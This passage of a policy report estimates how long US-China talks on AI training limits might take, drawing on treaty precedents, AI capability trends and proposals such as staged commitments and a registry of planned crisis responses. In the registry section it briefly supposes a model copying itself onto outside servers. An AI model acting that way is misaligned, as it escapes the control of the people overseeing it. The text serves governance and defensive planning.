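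Three to four years is a reasonable estimate for successful talks between the United States and China on a training limit. An incident channel or a joint statement would take less time, since the two governments have announced both within months. The total wait for a training limit would be longer than the estimate, which doesn't include the time before serious talks start, and nobody can say how long that will be.

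### How far AI moves during a negotiation

The Council of Europe's committee first met almost eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and finished the convention's text a year after GPT-4 was released. A week after the convention opened for signature, OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The convention states principles and doesn't mention specific techniques or amounts of computation, so these releases didn't make it obsolete.

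One measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in March 2025 that the best model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 50 minutes. It found that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months since 2024. By December 2026, 21 months after the report, it would reach about seven hours at the slower rate and more than thirty at the faster one. The typical arms control treaty took longer than 21 months to negotiate.

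The growth over a negotiation is 2 raised to the power (length of talks / doubling time).

| Length of talks | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months (the time allowed for red lines) | 4-fold | 13-fold |
| 2½ years (typical arms control treaty) | 20-fold | 180-fold |
| 4 years (Guest's middle estimate) | 120-fold | 4,100-fold |

If talks had opened in March 2025 and lasted four years, the length of tasks that models can do would have grown over that time from 50 minutes to about 100 hours at the slower rate, or to nearly two working years at the faster rate. These figures are extrapolations, and a trend measured on software tasks may not hold for other work or continue until 2029.

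The number of large models has also grown quickly. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first. All of them exceed the limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, also exceed it, by factors of about four and five. The list of companies to regulate could grow much longer during negotiations.

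Such comparisons show which parts of an agreement are likely to be out of date by the time it is signed. A training threshold would probably become outdated fastest, and a duty to report incidents much more slowly. The comparisons don't show how long governments need to negotiate, or that a slow agreement would be useless. Fast progress in AI can make governments more willing to negotiate by alarming them, or less willing by convincing them that stopping is too risky.

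### What could shorten the talks

Past agreements give some evidence that negotiators can save time by starting with fewer parties, setting an end date, or developing verification before the talks. The evidence is weaker for splitting the commitments into stages or keeping finished texts ready. Nobody has yet tried the newest proposal, a registry of planned responses.

Studies of trade talks consistently find that larger groups take longer. Scher and colleagues therefore propose an agreement led by the United States and China, which would be the first two members of a council that decides by consensus. Other countries would join later. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if only the United States stopped, but that the next competitor would probably need a couple of years if both countries stopped. Starting with two countries would leave some time to recruit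 the rest, though less than most treaties have taken.

Guest thought it more practical to start with slightly more countries. He expected China to refuse an agreement that left out American allies able to build advanced AI, such as Britain. He gave about even odds that the easiest route was for the United States and its allies to settle their position informally and then negotiate with China as a bloc, and 30 percent to direct talks between the two powers. His view depended on how closely the allies would act together. Keeping allies together can be difficult. During the NPT negotiations, the United States spent much of 1967 reassuring its allies about terms it had already discussed with the Soviet Union. Talks between two parties can also be slow, as they were for START I.

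Bearce and colleagues found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one, though this may be partly because the two kinds cover different subjects. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement nevertheless has no end date. A country could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use military force.

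Scher and colleagues have good reason to avoid a ban that ends on a known date, since each side could prepare to race as soon as it ended. But terms that are so hard to escape give governments more to fight over at the start, so by Fearon's reasoning the talks should take longer. Negotiators could compromise on a fixed first term with a vote on extending it, as the NPT's negotiators did. That would bring back some of the danger of a race when the term ends.

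The draft's training thresholds would be easier to change. A technical body could change them unless the United States or China objected, and in an emergency its director alone could change them for up to thirty days. Members would also review the whole agreement every three years. Governments could therefore sign without first finding the right thresholds, though they would probably argue instead about who runs the technical body.

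New START took eleven months partly because its negotiators could adapt inspections from START I. Verification can also begin before an agreement binds anyone, if governments are willing to pay for it. In 1996, governments set up a commission to prepare for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty is still not in force, but the commission has built a worldwide network of monitoring stations that has detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests.

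An agreement on AI would require building a great deal. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuous physical access until engineers had developed tamper-proof devices that could report what a chip was doing. Scher and colleagues suggest starting now with research on those devices, trial inspections using satellite images and public records, and exchanges of information about where large data centers are. Guest likewise considered work on monitoring computation the most valuable preparation.

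Better technology would not settle every dispute over inspections. Under the draft, a member that suspects cheating can request a short-notice inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A country has no such veto under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues also rely on American and Chinese intelligence services to watch each other, which is probably realistic, but it means a suspicion might never be confirmed on the ground. If the two governments wanted a stronger rule, they would have to negotiate inspections that neither could veto, the issue that held up chemical weapons talks for years.

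**Commitments in stages.** Scher and colleagues also describe a path of six stages, which they present as a hypothetical example:

1. The American and Chinese leaders promise not to use AI for certain purposes, including a first cyberattack on power grids, hospitals or other vital services. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They open secure channels, tell each other in confidence about their most important AI systems every year, and give notice of very large training runs.
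3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect, and other countries join.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, which could take decades.
6. Governments allow its development under continued supervision.

The two governments have taken up parts of this sequence out of order. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, and the understanding on military decisions resembles the promises in the first stage. They have not announced a promise on cyberattacks, yearly disclosures or notice of training runs.

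Negotiating in stages brings the first commitment forward, but binding limits can still take many years to follow, as they did in the climate talks. Suppose a single negotiation on a training limit would take four years, while a staged one would take six months for the promises, another year for the disclosures and another three years for the limit. The staged route would produce something useful much earlier, but the limit would come six months later than under a single negotiation. Staging could still be faster overall if the disclosures settled arguments that would otherwise have delayed the limit, or slower if a government used each new stage to reopen old arguments.

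**Texts ready in advance.** Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements that they can adopt when a crisis makes them willing. Governments would have to agree beforehand on the basic scope, wording and main obligations. The text would need separate modules, so that leaders could choose the parts that fitted the crisis, and a procedure for later changes. Somebody, preferably an existing institution, would have to be ready to carry it out.

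The best evidence for drafting before a crisis comes from Chernobyl, where earlier guidelines allowed experts to write two conventions within months of the accident. In the fisheries talks, however, negotiators had fifteen years of drafts and still could not agree on the most important ban. A draft saves time on wording, but it may not help settle a dispute over who gives up what. Governments drafting before a crisis can also postpone the hardest questions, such as enforcement and cost. Wilkinson and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it lets work begin, but those questions are the most likely to delay adoption later. Any draft on AI would also need regular updating, or its definitions would be out of date when the crisis came.

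Some preparations would not need a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, extend its crisis procedures to market failures caused by AI, and that the UN's technology office write procedures for incidents that cross borders. They would also give national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, with enough money and staff. Governments would decide beforehand which events would trigger emergency powers, and courts would supervise how officials used them. Companies would keep emergency contacts in government and build in ways to shut down a dangerous model. These measures might reduce the damage from a crisis even if no international agreement followed. They could also shorten negotiations, because officials would already have agreed on facts and channels of communication, but nobody has measured by how much.

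In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) observes that AI companies have written detailed plans for preventing accidents but few for responding together when prevention fails. He proposes a public registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each AI company, cloud provider, operator of vital services and government agency would file a plan stating what it would do, what would trigger its response and what resources it had set aside. For example, if a model copied itself onto outside servers, a cloud provider might promise to suspend the accounts involved within an hour, and an agency might promise to warn other governments within a day. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps.

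Mengesha's precedents are existing systems for coordinating responses to emergencies. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for reporting outbreaks, the IAEA has a standard scale for classifying nuclear accidents, and American agencies each lead on particular kinds of infrastructure. These precedents show that governments can agree on procedures beforehand, but also that they sometimes ignore them, as many did when they restricted travel during COVID-19 against WHO's advice.

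Mengesha also cites the threshold experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, arguing that people stop cooperating partly because they can't predict what others will do. The experiments support him less than he suggests. Players in every group announced what they planned to contribute, and groups that did not know the threshold still failed, so publishing plans would probably not be enough. Mengesha expects this problem and would attach consequences to the plans, such as a bond that a company forfeits if it fails to act as promised, or easier access to government contracts for companies with good plans. He concedes that companies will resist, because a published plan limits their freedom and reveals what they are willing to give up.

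A national government could require its own companies to file plans, but no authority could collect a bond from the United States or China. The two countries could still borrow the simplest part of the idea. Before the next meeting of their dialogue, each could list five or ten events that would lead it to use the incident channel, and what it would tell the other side. Exchanging the lists would take weeks rather than years, reveal few secrets, and help define what counts as an incident, which the channel still lacks.
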